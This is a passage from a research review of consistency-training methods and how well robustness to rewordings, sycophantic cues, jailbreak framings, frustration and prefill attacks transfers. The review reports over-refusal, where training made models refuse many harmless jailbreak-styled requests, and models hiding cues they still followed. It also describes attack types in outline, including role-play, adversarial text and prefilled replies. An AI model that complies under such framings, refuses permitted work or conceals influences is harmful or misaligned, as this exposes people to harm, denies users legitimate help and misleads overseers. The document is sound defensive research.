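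Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss on the correct answers, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the model's token probabilities under two wordings, averaged over the answer's positions, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $\mathrm{JS}$ is a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ and is zero when the two distributions match.

CoIN, from *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (2024), trains a model so that its hidden states become more similar for two wordings of the same question and less similar for different questions.

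Sadrieh and Štefánik scored generated answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows scores averaged over the four models. "Best" and "worst" refer to the best and worst template for each test dataset.

| Training method | Average | Best | Worst | Gap as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 56% |
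| All shuffled | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 45% |
| All in one batch | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 40% |
| One at a time | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 42% |
| PPCL | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 47% |
| CoIN | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 43% |

Training on many templates transferred to unfamiliar tasks, where it raised the score on the worst template but hardly changed the score on the best one. Extra training steps don't explain the gain. When Sadrieh and Štefánik trained the baseline for five passes through the data on the two small models, its worst-template scores reached only 0.24 and 0.35, compared with 0.36 and 0.45 for one-at-a-time training.

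However, Sadrieh and Štefánik still found a large gap, amounting to 40–57% of performance across all methods. The gap was 57% for the single-template baseline and 40–47% for the methods that use many templates. The two methods with an explicit invariance term did no better overall than simple changes to the order of the data.

The averages hide differences between models. One-at-a-time training helped the small models most, raising the worst-template score from 0.21 to 0.36 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 on Qwen3 0.6B. On Llama 3.1 8B it lowered that score from 0.52 to 0.49, and only CoIN scored slightly above the baseline. On Qwen3 8B, CoIN had the highest average score and random shuffling had the best worst-template score. The scoring method also matters. On Llama 3.1 8B, PPCL led on both average and worst-template accuracy when the score came from ranking the listed options instead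 of from generated text.

Model size may not be the reason for these differences. Sadrieh and Štefánik updated every weight in the small models, but trained the 8B models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. They also didn't tune CoIN's settings, and they tuned the strength of PPCL's penalty only on the small models, so better settings might narrow some of the gaps.

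### A template can be good for one question and bad for another

The accuracy gap between the best and worst templates can understate how much a model's answers depend on wording. Suppose a dataset has two questions, and a model answers the first correctly only under template 1 and the second correctly only under template 2. Both templates score 50%, so the gap is zero, even though switching templates changes whether each answer is correct.

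Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis built on the same experiments, measured how often this happens. For each question, he took the difference between its scores under its own best and worst templates, and averaged these differences to get a local span. The global span is the ordinary gap between the best and worst templates for the whole dataset. The share of the sensitivity that no fixed ranking of templates can explain is

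$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}.$$

In the two-question example, $\rho$ is 100%. Across the test datasets and models, $\rho$ averaged 54%, and it exceeded 70% on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult inference questions. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a passage, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question.

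Having everyone use the best template therefore wouldn't remove most of the prompt sensitivity. A new template can also change many individual answers while leaving the average score unchanged, which makes a test of transfer harder to interpret.

### Why the consistency terms added so little

PPCL might have failed because its penalty didn't make predictions agree across templates even in training, or because that agreement didn't carry over to new tasks and templates. To tell these apart, Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the divergence between templates after training. Their validation data contained new questions from the training tasks, in the training templates. Their test data used new tasks and new templates. The table gives the divergence in the models' predictions for the first token of the answer, where lower values mean closer agreement. The rival in each column is whichever other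 many-template method had the lowest divergence there.

| Model | PPCL, validation | Best rival, validation | PPCL, test | Best rival, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.088 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0.102 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.056 | 0.039 | 0.069 | 0.070 |

On both Llama models, PPCL had the lowest divergence on validation data but not on the test tasks. On the 1B model, it was the worst of the many-template methods on the test tasks. This is what we would expect if the penalty taught the model to treat particular templates alike but not to ignore wording in general. The Qwen results fit that explanation less well, because PPCL didn't have the lowest validation divergence on either Qwen model, and on Qwen3 8B it had the lowest test divergence by a negligible margin.

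Even where PPCL led on validation, its lead was small, because training on many templates had already removed most of the divergence, leaving little for an explicit penalty to reduce. On Llama 3.2 1B, random shuffling alone cut validation divergence from the single-template baseline's 0.109 to 0.032.

On the test tasks, the same baseline had a divergence of 0.070, lower than that of any many-template method on that model, but it also had by far the lowest worst-template score. Agreement on the first token is therefore a poor measure of whether a model answers well under every template.

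CoIN's penalty also worked at the token where training applied it. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured how much more similar the hidden states were for two wordings of one question than for different questions. At the last token of the correct answer, where CoIN applies its loss, this difference was 0.74 to 0.79 for CoIN and at most 0.063 for any other method. At the last token of the prompt, before the model has seen an answer, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and the best simple schedule did better than CoIN on the Llama models.

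The design of the training pairs may explain this result. Two wordings of the same question share an answer, while Sadrieh chose the contrasting questions to have different answers. A hidden state taken after the answer can therefore separate these groups just by encoding the answer, even if the model has learned nothing about paraphrases. This shortcut doesn't help when the model has to produce the answer itself.

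### Conflicting updates from different templates

Sadrieh and Štefánik also investigated why the order of the data might matter. While training the Llama models with all templates in one batch, they computed a separate gradient for each template. A gradient gives the direction in which training would move each parameter. For 57% of the parameters of the 1B model and 64% of the trainable parameters of the 8B model, the gradients of at least two templates pointed in opposite directions. They argue that mixing templates in a batch results in a compromise between competing updates, and that single-template batches do better because they avoid it.

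The percentages sound worse than they are. If $T$ templates each chose a direction by tossing a fair coin, the chance that at least two disagreed on a given parameter would be $1 - 2^{1-T}$, which is 94% for five templates. The measured rates are well below that. The gradients had an average cosine similarity of about 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Averaging them lost only 18–20% of their length. For five gradients of equal length, a similarity of 0.54 implies just such a loss:

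$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 + 4 \times 0.54}{5}} \approx 0.20.$$

Much of what the model should learn was therefore the same across templates. The templates conflicted most in the early layers, which are closest to the wording of the prompt. In the attention parts of Llama 3.1 8B, the conflict rate fell from 81% in the first layer to 57% in the last.

The explanation for the advantage of one-at-a-time training has gaps. Using one template per batch doesn't remove the conflict, since the next batch may push the same parameter back. With small steps of plain gradient descent, the total movement would be nearly the same either way. The optimiser in these experiments rescales its updates, though, so the order could still matter. The two schedules also differ in the variety of questions the model sees at each step, since a batch that holds every version of each question has room for fewer questions. The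 advantage is also narrow. All-in-one-batch training had the higher worst-template score on three of the four models, and one-at-a-time training scored higher mainly on the small models' best templates.

An intervention provides better evidence that conflict between templates matters. Prompt-TIES, one of Sadrieh's methods, first drops the smallest 20% of each template's gradient entries. For each parameter, it then chooses a direction by a vote weighted by gradient size and averages only the gradients that agree with that direction. This method and a variant that drops entries at random nearly halved the variance of scores across templates for individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. That result holds for the two small models, where training updated every weight. It suggests that resolving conflicts between known templates can make a model less sensitive to new ones.

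### Training towards the majority answer

A second line of work reports much clearer transfer. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) train a model without using correct answers. They give the model each question under every available template. If more than half of the templates produce the same answer, they train the model to give that answer under all of them. Otherwise they skip the question. The majority answer replaces the clean-prompt answer that BCT uses as its target, because no template here counts as the clean one.

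A second term in the loss aligns the model's probabilities. From the templates that voted with the majority, the method selects the few with the most confident answers, a set called $T$. The remaining templates form a set $S$, and training pulls each of them towards the average of the confident ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{flip}} = \frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_s \,\|\, \bar q_T\big).$$

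Here $q_s$ is the model's distribution over the tokens of the majority answer under template $s$, $\bar q_T$ is the average of those distributions over $T$, and the weight $w$ grows with the gap in confidence between the two sets. Another term draws the confident templates closer to one another. If all templates already agree with enough confidence, only that term and the training on the majority answer apply.

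Hejabi and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 11 datasets, training on each separately. On average, the chance that two randomly chosen templates gave the same answer rose by 11.6 percentage points. The F1 score, which measures accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms, rose by 8.9 points. Training on the majority answer alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, so the alignment term added little here as well.

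The majority answer can also be wrong, in which case training can make the model more consistent in its mistakes. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the untrained model's F1 score was only 11.5. Training raised agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered F1 to 10.0.

These results come from training and testing on the same templates. To test transfer, Hejabi and colleagues held back some templates on four datasets. RTE, a set of inference questions, has 10 templates, so they trained on the first five and tested on the other five. Each of the three rounds of ANLI has 15 templates, and they trained on either the first five or the first 10 and tested on the last five.

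The trained model had higher F1 and agreement on the held-out templates than the untrained model, and its scores varied less between those templates. Training on more templates generally helped. The first round of ANLI gained most, improving steadily as templates were added, and the second round gained moderately. The third round dipped slightly with 10 templates and recovered with 15, but the full set of 15 includes the test templates, so runs that use it don't measure transfer. RTE did well with only five templates.

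### Why one experiment shows more transfer than the other

Both experiments use the same 11 datasets, but Hejabi and colleagues trained on them and held back some of their templates, while Sadrieh and Štefánik kept all 11 out of training. Models in the first experiment had therefore already trained on the tasks for which they were given new templates, whereas models in the second had to infer an unfamiliar task from the template. Poor results in the second experiment could come from difficulty with the wording, the task or both.

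The baselines also differ. Hejabi and colleagues compared their held-out results with the untrained model, so their reported gain includes anything that ordinary training on the task would also have taught. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared theirs with a model already trained on one template per dataset. Their one-at-a-time training reached an average score of 0.53, while the untrained Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.05. But that untrained model could barely follow instructions, while the one Hejabi and colleagues started with could, so the two papers' gains over untrained models aren't directly comparable.

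Ordinary fine-tuning on a single instruction can make a model much less sensitive to unseen wordings. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction and without a consistency loss, then measured the standard deviation of their performance across unseen paraphrases of that instruction. Training cut this deviation by about 54–71% at 1.7B and 4B parameters. At 8B, where the untrained model was already much less sensitive, there was no statistically clear change.

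*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to draw numbers from a stated probability distribution. Although training used a single template, all 12 models varied less across reworded prompts after training than before. The smallest Qwen models still had the most trouble when the prompt gave the same parameters in JSON, so a change of layout can be harder to handle than a change of wording.

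Hejabi and colleagues also trained on one dataset and tested on the 10 others, which is closer to a test on unseen tasks. Compared again with the untrained model, F1 rose in 74 of 80 pairings and agreement in 64, with average gains of 7.6 and 7.5 points. Some of the pairs are closely related datasets, such as the three rounds of ANLI, so part of this transfer is between similar tasks.

An experiment could separate the explanations by testing new templates on familiar tasks, with ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline. *Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (CoIN) comes closer to this than either study. It trained on paraphrases, and its tests included typos, substituted words and irrelevant text at the end of the instruction. According to Hejabi and colleagues, CoIN's average accuracy on these tests was 2.5% better than that of continued instruction tuning, a modest gain on kinds of changes it wasn't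 trained on. Together, the results suggest that training on varied wordings usually helps with new wordings of a familiar task, and that much of the help comes from learning the task.

All of these experiments measured performance on harmless tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik didn't test whether their models refused harmful requests, and Hejabi and colleagues list jailbreak-style attacks among the changes they left out. The nearest evidence on user pressure comes from *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026). Models trained to keep a correct medical answer under pressure resisted almost as well after GPT-4o reworded or translated the pressure prompts.

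## Transfer to unseen biases and jailbreak framings

Biasing cues and jailbreak framings go further than a paraphrase, because they push the model towards a particular response. Papers often report that training generalises to "held-out" cues or tasks, but that can mean three different things. Suppose a developer trains a model to ignore users who suggest an answer to a multiple-choice question. The developer could then test it on:

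- **New questions:** the user makes the same kind of suggestion about questions from other datasets.
- **New cues from the same family:** the pressure still comes from the user but takes another form, such as asking "Are you sure?" after the model answers.
- **Cues from another family:** the user expresses no opinion, but the worked examples before the question contain a misleading pattern.

A test on new questions shows that the model didn't just memorise its training examples, but only the other two tests can measure how it responds to changes that weren't on the developer's list.

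### One trained bias and eight others

Chua and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind with BCT, using nine biases and seven question-answering tasks. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to ignore a user's suggested answer on questions from three datasets, then tested it on 600 questions from four others, except for two biases that needed separate tasks. Because the untrained biases were tested on new questions, the experiment measured transfer to new biases and new questions together.

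They measure the biased reasoning rate. For most biases, this is how often the model picks a particular wrong option when the prompt is biased towards it, minus how often it picks that option when the prompt is neutral. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order biases, it is how often the model changes its answer.

They also trained a control model on the same amount of text, using clean prompts and GPT-3.5-Turbo's own responses. This shows the effect of further training without biased prompts. The table gives biased reasoning rates in percent, averaged over eight training runs for each method.

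| Bias | What the prompt contains | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user favours one option | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Are you sure? | The user questions a correct first answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong example | A worked example gives a wrong answer to the same question | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Squares | A black square marks right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
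| Distractor fact | Trivia about the first letter of one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Hindsight | Examples where the outcome of a bet matches its expected value, then a bet where it doesn't | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Post hoc | A wrong answer appears as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument | Reasoning in support of a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Position | Two texts to compare, shown in both orders | 51 | 48 | 49 |
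| Average of the eight untrained biases | | 43 | 38 | 27 |

On new questions with the trained bias, the rate fell by 86%. The average rate for the eight untrained biases fell by 37%, from 43% to 27%. The control lowered that average by about five points, so BCT's average was about 29% below the control's.

Chua and colleagues class only one of the untrained cues, "Are you sure?", as sycophancy, and its rate fell by two thirds. The other seven untrained cues averaged 41% before training, 37% in the control and 28% after BCT. So the effect of BCT did transfer beyond the trained family, but it was smaller there than the headline figure.

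BCT did better than the control on every untrained bias except position, but the reductions behind the average ranged from 5% to 71%. Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern in these differences. They thought the wrong example and post hoc biases were perhaps the most similar to the training cue, because both explicitly present an option as correct, but the wrong example bias fell by 71% and the post hoc bias by only 26%. Mintun and colleagues could predict transfer between image corruptions from their similarity inside a network, but human judgements of similarity seem to predict transfer less well for these biases.

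Chua and colleagues suggest that the argument bias persisted because the model copies faulty reasoning from the prompt, whereas the other cues draw it towards a particular option. They point out that position bias involves no biasing text in the prompt for the model to ignore. Both explanations are plausible, but the team offered them after seeing the results, and the experiment doesn't test them.

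### What affected the transfer, and what it didn't reach

Training on varied wordings of one bias reduced untrained biases more than training on a single wording did. When Chua and colleagues used a single wording of the suggestion instead of many, the untrained biases fell by only 20% on average, compared with 12% in the control.

The correction also carried over from direct answers to written reasoning. In another run, the biased training prompts asked for an answer without reasoning. When this model was tested with reasoning, its average rate on the untrained biases was 30% lower than before training. Training with reasoning still worked better on every bias.

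Training against suggestions did not make the model less sensitive to how a question was worded. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten versions of each test question, with changes such as slang, typos and irrelevant context. They then measured the entropy of the model's answers across the versions, which is zero when all ten answers agree. The entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either BCT or control training. GPT-4's own entropy was 0.76 bits, so there was room to improve.

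Chua and colleagues found that the training also made the model worse at following unusual instructions, such as repeating a text exactly, mistakes included. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, compared with 49.5% in the control. They suspect that the model had learned to disregard user instructions that look misleading.

### A later test on two open-weight models

Imran and colleagues tested BCT on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. They trained the models on the argument bias, one of the two that had hardly changed in the earlier experiment, then tested them on that bias and five others: suggested answer, wrong example, squares, distractor fact and post hoc. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark.

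BCT reduced the trained bias in both models. The average across the five untrained biases fell significantly for Llama but not for GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because GPT-OSS-20B's post hoc bias rose significantly. Post hoc was the only bias tested over several turns of conversation. It had fallen in GPT-3.5-Turbo after training on suggested answers. The model, the training cue and the test questions all differed, so we can't say which caused the reversal.

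Their main measure is also noisier than the biased reasoning rate. It counts how often the answer switches to the option the cue favours when the cue is added, without subtracting switches away from that option. A model that ignored the cue and guessed at random among five options would still make such a switch on 16% of questions.

After BCT, both models mentioned the cue less often in answers that switched towards it. This side effect appeared on the trained bias and on the average of the untrained ones, and it transferred more reliably than BCT's benefit. Controls that Imran and colleagues trained on two copies of each clean prompt indicate that fine-tuning alone didn't cause the drop. On average, GPT-OSS-20B therefore mentioned untrained cues less often in switched answers without becoming more resistant to those cues.

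*Rate matching*, an alternative method, avoided most of this. It rewards the model for choosing the favoured option as often with the cue as without it, and does not constrain the rest of the response. It reduced the trained bias less than BCT did but transferred better, lowering the average untrained bias in both models.

### Sycophancy in Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues trained five Google models on the same three datasets that Chua and colleagues used, then tested them on MMLU. The cue was a user's suggested answer in both training and testing, so the test used new questions but not a new type of cue. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong option the user suggested.

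| Model | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

BCT and ACT both clearly reduced sycophancy in the four Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was the least sycophantic before training, BCT gave a small gain and ACT's gain was within the margin of error.

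In Irpan and colleagues' tests, BCT cut the rate of choosing the suggested answer by 23–36%, compared with 86% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Part of the difference arises because they didn't subtract the wrong answers a model would have given anyway. Without that subtraction, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate fell from 35.5% to 15.6%, a reduction of 56%. The rest may come from the models or the training set-up. For instance, Irpan and colleagues updated only the attention parts of each network.

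The models may also have learned to avoid suggestions instead of ignoring them, since Irpan and colleagues describe training prompts in which the user prefers an incorrect answer. However, they also say they followed the earlier setup, in which the suggestion was sometimes correct.

BCT and ACT gave similar results on the trained cue but changed the network in different ways. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, and ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. In the earlier toy models, two internal corrections could give the same result on a trained cue but different results on an unseen one. Irpan and colleagues tested no other sycophancy cue, so we don't know whether this happens with BCT and ACT for sycophancy.

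### Jailbreaks with partly new framings

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues wrapped harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset in framings such as role-play, long lists of harmless requests, and adversarial text before or after the request.

They measured attack success on two other datasets: the jailbreak dataset ClearHarm and a subset of WildguardTest made up of jailbreak attempts. The requests were therefore new, but the framings were only partly new. An appendix describes the tests as a mix of seen and unseen jailbreaks, but doesn't name the unseen ones or give separate scores for them.

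They also used XSTest and WildJailbreak to measure how often the models answered harmless requests that look harmful. Each cell in the table gives percentages before training, after BCT and after ACT.

| Model | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 2.1 / 16.9 | 39.2 / 16.8 / 21.9 | 69.8 / 67.4 / 69.8 | 95.2 / 92.2 / 93.3 |
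| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 3.5 / 13.5 | 44.4 / 17.4 / 24.6 | 74.4 / 72.1 / 75.6 | 93.3 / 90.5 / 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 33.7 / 72.4 | 51.4 / 20.3 / 43.2 | 89.5 / 86.0 / 89.5 | 98.1 / 92.4 / 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 11.0 / 56.3 | 55.5 / 18.4 / 38.7 | 93.0 / 93.0 / 94.2 | 97.1 / 89.4 / 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 2.9 / 52.2 | 47.2 / 8.4 / 24.0 | 89.5 / 77.9 / 81.4 | 98.1 / 73.1 / 95.2 |

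The combined scores still give an upper bound on attack success under unseen framings after BCT. If a share $u$ of the test prompts used unseen framings and overall attack success was $r$, then success under those framings was at most $r/u$. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on ClearHarm, $r$ was 2.9%, so even if only a tenth of the prompts used unseen framings, at most 29% of those attacks succeeded. That would probably be an improvement, but the success rate for those framings before training is unknown.

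The same limit is almost useless for Gemma 3 4B. Its attack success rate after BCT was 33.7%, so if a third of the prompts used unseen framings, all of those attacks could have succeeded.

Lower attack success may also reflect a greater tendency to refuse. Irpan and colleagues compared their methods with the untrained model, without a clean-prompt control like the one in Chua's experiment. When they trained Gemma 3 4B on responses from the older Gemma 2, attack success on ClearHarm fell to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT. Reducing attack success therefore did not require training the model to match its own clean responses, and training it to refuse wrapped requests may account for much of the effect.

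The results on harmless requests support the same conclusion. After BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate on the WildJailbreak requests, which are harmless but written in the style of a jailbreak, rose from 2% to about 27%. The training data contained only harmful requests, so a jailbreak framing always came with a refusal. A model could fit that data by treating the framing itself as a reason to refuse. It would then refuse some new attacks, but it would also refuse harmless requests, and it would be responding to the framing instead of ignoring it.

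BCT lowered the WildJailbreak answer rate less for the Gemma models, by about 3 to 8 points. These estimates are rough, because they rest on only 105 WildJailbreak requests (and 86 in XSTest) and an AI judge decided what counted as a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the drop. Other BCT settings also produced smaller drops, but with smaller safety gains.

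### Can held-out biases stand in for unknown ones?

Chua and colleagues hoped that success on held-out biases would extend to undiscovered ones, but said only that BCT "may hold promise". Their test on eight biases is weaker evidence for this than it might seem, because they chose both the training bias and the test biases.

The test biases come mostly from earlier papers and exclude some that had little effect on GPT-3.5-Turbo. This selection makes sense for measuring a reduction in bias, but the test can't show whether training makes a model sensitive to a cue it previously ignored. GPT-OSS-20B got worse on the post hoc bias, which is a reason to check for this.

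The prompts in the post hoc, wrong example, argument and distractor fact tests included a warning that the cue might be wrong or irrelevant. BCT could have helped partly by making the model heed such warnings, which prompts with an undiscovered bias wouldn't include. This can't explain all of the transfer, since the model also improved a lot on "Are you sure?" and the squares, which had no such warning.

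Of the eight biases, position may be the most like an undiscovered one, because nobody can remove it by deleting text or write a clean version of the prompt, since the options must appear in some order. BCT did no better than the control on position bias.

Even if the eight biases were a random sample of all biases, they would say little about the next one. The rate after BCT, as a fraction of the rate before, averaged 0.60 across the eight, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a ninth bias is

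$$0.60 \pm 2.36 \times 0.26 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{8}} \approx 0.60 \pm 0.65.$$

That range runs from complete removal of the bias to an increase of about 25%. More test questions wouldn't narrow it much.

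## Transfer from one kind of pressure to another

The biases in the last section mostly pulled models towards wrong answers, and the jailbreaks towards complying with harmful requests. Other kinds of pressure can change a model's tone or the character it plays. Gautam and colleagues trained models against one kind of pressure, which they call a threat, and tested them on others. Some effects were large, but the most striking case of harm in their results may come from a mislabelled column.

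### Matching MLP states and attention patterns

They compared BCT and ACT with two new methods that also match something inside the network. In each transformer layer, attention moves information between token positions, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Attention consists of several heads, each with its own weights for how much one position draws on the others.

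MLP consistency training, or MLPCT, matches the values inside the MLPs on the clean and wrapped prompts. Attention consistency training, or AttCT, matches the attention weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLPCT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\big[1 - \cos(m^{\mathrm{wrapped}}_{t,l},\, m^{\mathrm{clean}}_{t,l})\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AttCT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l,k}\big[\mathrm{JS}(a^{\mathrm{wrapped}}_{t,l,k} \,\|\, a^{\mathrm{clean}}_{t,l,k})\big].$$

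Here $m_{t,l}$ is the vector of MLP values at position $t$ in layer $l$, $a_{t,l,k}$ is the attention distribution of head $k$, and $\mathrm{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. As in ACT, the positions are the final tokens that both prompts share. MLPCT trains only the attention parts and freezes the MLPs, so the model can lower the loss only by changing what information reaches the MLPs.

The internal methods reduced sycophancy far more than BCT did. On MMLU, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT each removed at least 90% of the suggested-answer bias on average across five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, while BCT removed 5%. On jailbreaks, AttCT was the only method to lower average attack success on ClearHarm, from 35% to 27%. On Qwen3-4B, however, it raised attack success from 6% to 27%.

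BCT's poor result is surprising because it had worked well on ClearHarm for Irpan and colleagues, including on Gemma 3 27B. The new experiment may have used too little jailbreak training, since only 164 requests passed the filter for that model and training ran for 500 steps.

### One model, four threats

For the cross-threat test, Gautam and colleagues took three trained versions of Gemma 3 27B and measured each on four threats.

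- **Sycophancy:** the biased reasoning rate after training divided by the rate before. A ratio of 1.00 means no change, and 0 means the bias has gone.
- **Jailbreaks:** attack success on ClearHarm.
- **Frustration:** how distressed the model sounds when a user keeps rejecting its answers. An AI judge scores each reply from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (breakdown), and the measure is the average over 20 turns on maths puzzles.
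- **Prefill attacks:** the attacker writes the opening words of the model's own reply, so that the model continues from an apparent agreement to help. The measure is the compliance rate with the added opening minus the rate without it.

In the frustration test from *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), the user gives neutral rejections such as "that's not right, try again", whether or not the answer was correct. Gemma 27B gave highly frustrated replies 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

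The table gives all the results. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | Sycophancy ratio | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Prefill attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, with BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 (label in doubt) | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy and nearly eliminated frustration, though the training data contained neither. It had no effect on jailbreaks themselves. Training on sycophancy barely changed jailbreak success and made frustration worse. Training on frustration appears to have made the model much easier to jailbreak.

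### The jailbreak figure with two labels

Gautam and colleagues call the last of these results negative transfer. They suggest that frustration training taught the model to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Gautam, Shah and colleagues repeat this interpretation in a summary post and call the reason predictable.

However, the paper's appendix on frustration gives the same two numbers, 0.49 and 0.87, as the share of ClearHarm requests that the model *refused*. Shah's earlier post on the experiment, *Gemma Gets Help*, also reports that refusals rose from 49% to 87%. If these are refusal rates, attack success fell to about 13%, and frustration training defended against jailbreaks better than the jailbreak training in the row above it.

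The two labels can't both be right. The untrained model's result doesn't show which one is, because the model refused about half of the requests, and a rate near one half looks the same under either label. The refusal reading seems more likely to me than a coincidence of rounding.

The appendix compares refusal rates for six versions of the model on all 179 requests and consistently describes them as refusals, so the most likely explanation is that someone copied refusal rates into the attack-success column of the main table.

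The appendix also reports a control missing from the main table, in which Gautam and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 1,868 ordinary instructions, the same number of examples as in the frustration training. This copy refused 65% of the requests. If the refusal label is correct, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 16 of the 38 points gained, and frustration training accounts for the other 22.

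### Do threats transfer when they need the same correction?

Gautam and colleagues propose that training against one threat helps with another when both need the same correction, and backfires when they need opposite corrections. Sycophancy and jailbreaks, for example, both involve misleading pressure that the model should resist. This explanation is plausible, but the table supports it poorly.

Jailbreak training cut frustration by 82%, which contradicts the claim that the two need opposite corrections, since training on either should then make the other worse. With the refusal label, training on either one helped with the other. This resolves the contradiction, but it means that frustration and jailbreaks can no longer serve as the main example of opposite corrections.

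In the jailbreak row, attack success was 0.49 before training and 0.51 after, so there is no sign that the model learned the correction it supposedly carried over to sycophancy. Yet on this model, jailbreak training left only 42% of the sycophancy bias, while BCT on sycophancy data left 92% on MMLU questions and 66% on a second multiple-choice test. Something other than a shared correction may have lowered these scores. For instance, a habit of giving short, firm replies would reduce frustration scores because the judge rates only tone.

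The rise in frustration after sycophancy training may come from the method rather than the threat. That row used MLPCT, while the other two used BCT. When Gautam and colleagues applied MLPCT directly to frustration data, the frustration score rose to 5.87, close to the 5.91 after sycophancy training.

Prefill attacks became less effective in all three rows. An improvement this uniform could be a general effect of fine-tuning, and the table has no control to rule that out. The table's baseline of 0.52 may also be wrong. On another set of prefill attacks, untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored exactly 0.52, while untrained Gemma scored 0.36. The match with Llama's score may be a coincidence, but if the baseline were 0.36, almost none of the improvement would remain.

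Shah's broader explanation is that each kind of pressure pulls the model away from its usual assistant persona, and consistency training teaches it to keep that persona. This predicts mostly positive transfer, which fits the rise in refusals but fits other results for the frustration-trained model less well. For example, when a prompt included an argument for a wrong option, that model's biased reasoning rate was 14.4 points higher than before training.

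The evidence is too limited to distinguish between these explanations. All of it comes from one base model, trained with small LoRA adapters. Gautam and colleagues write that they "cherry-picked" the three interventions because each was strong against its own threat, and they acknowledge that transfer between threats is not yet well understood. A better test would apply every method to every threat, include a fine-tuning control, and record beforehand which pairs of threats should share a correction.

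The results in the frustration column may not apply to newer models either. In *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah found much less frustration in Gemma 4 under the same treatment.

### Why the timing of the pressure matters

The internal methods removed most suggested-answer bias but failed on prefill attacks and frustration. Part of the reason follows from how a language model reads text. Each position can draw information only from earlier positions, so text added after the prompt can't change the activations within it. For every position $t$ in the prompt,

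$$h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{prompt} + \text{prefill}) = h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{prompt}).$$

The clean and wrapped activations over the prompt are therefore identical before training begins. The loss and its gradient are both zero, so the model learns nothing about the attack. The same holds for MLP values and attention weights.

BCT works on the model's output, which the prefill does affect. Training on prefill attacks with BCT reduced the attack rate to zero on both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. ACT left Llama's rate almost unchanged at 50%, but Gemma's rose from 36% to 80%. ACT's zero loss can't have caused that rise, so it must have come from something else in the training run or from the test, which used only 50 prompts. The comparison between the two methods isn't entirely even, because the BCT run also included a small loss term for ready-made refusals.

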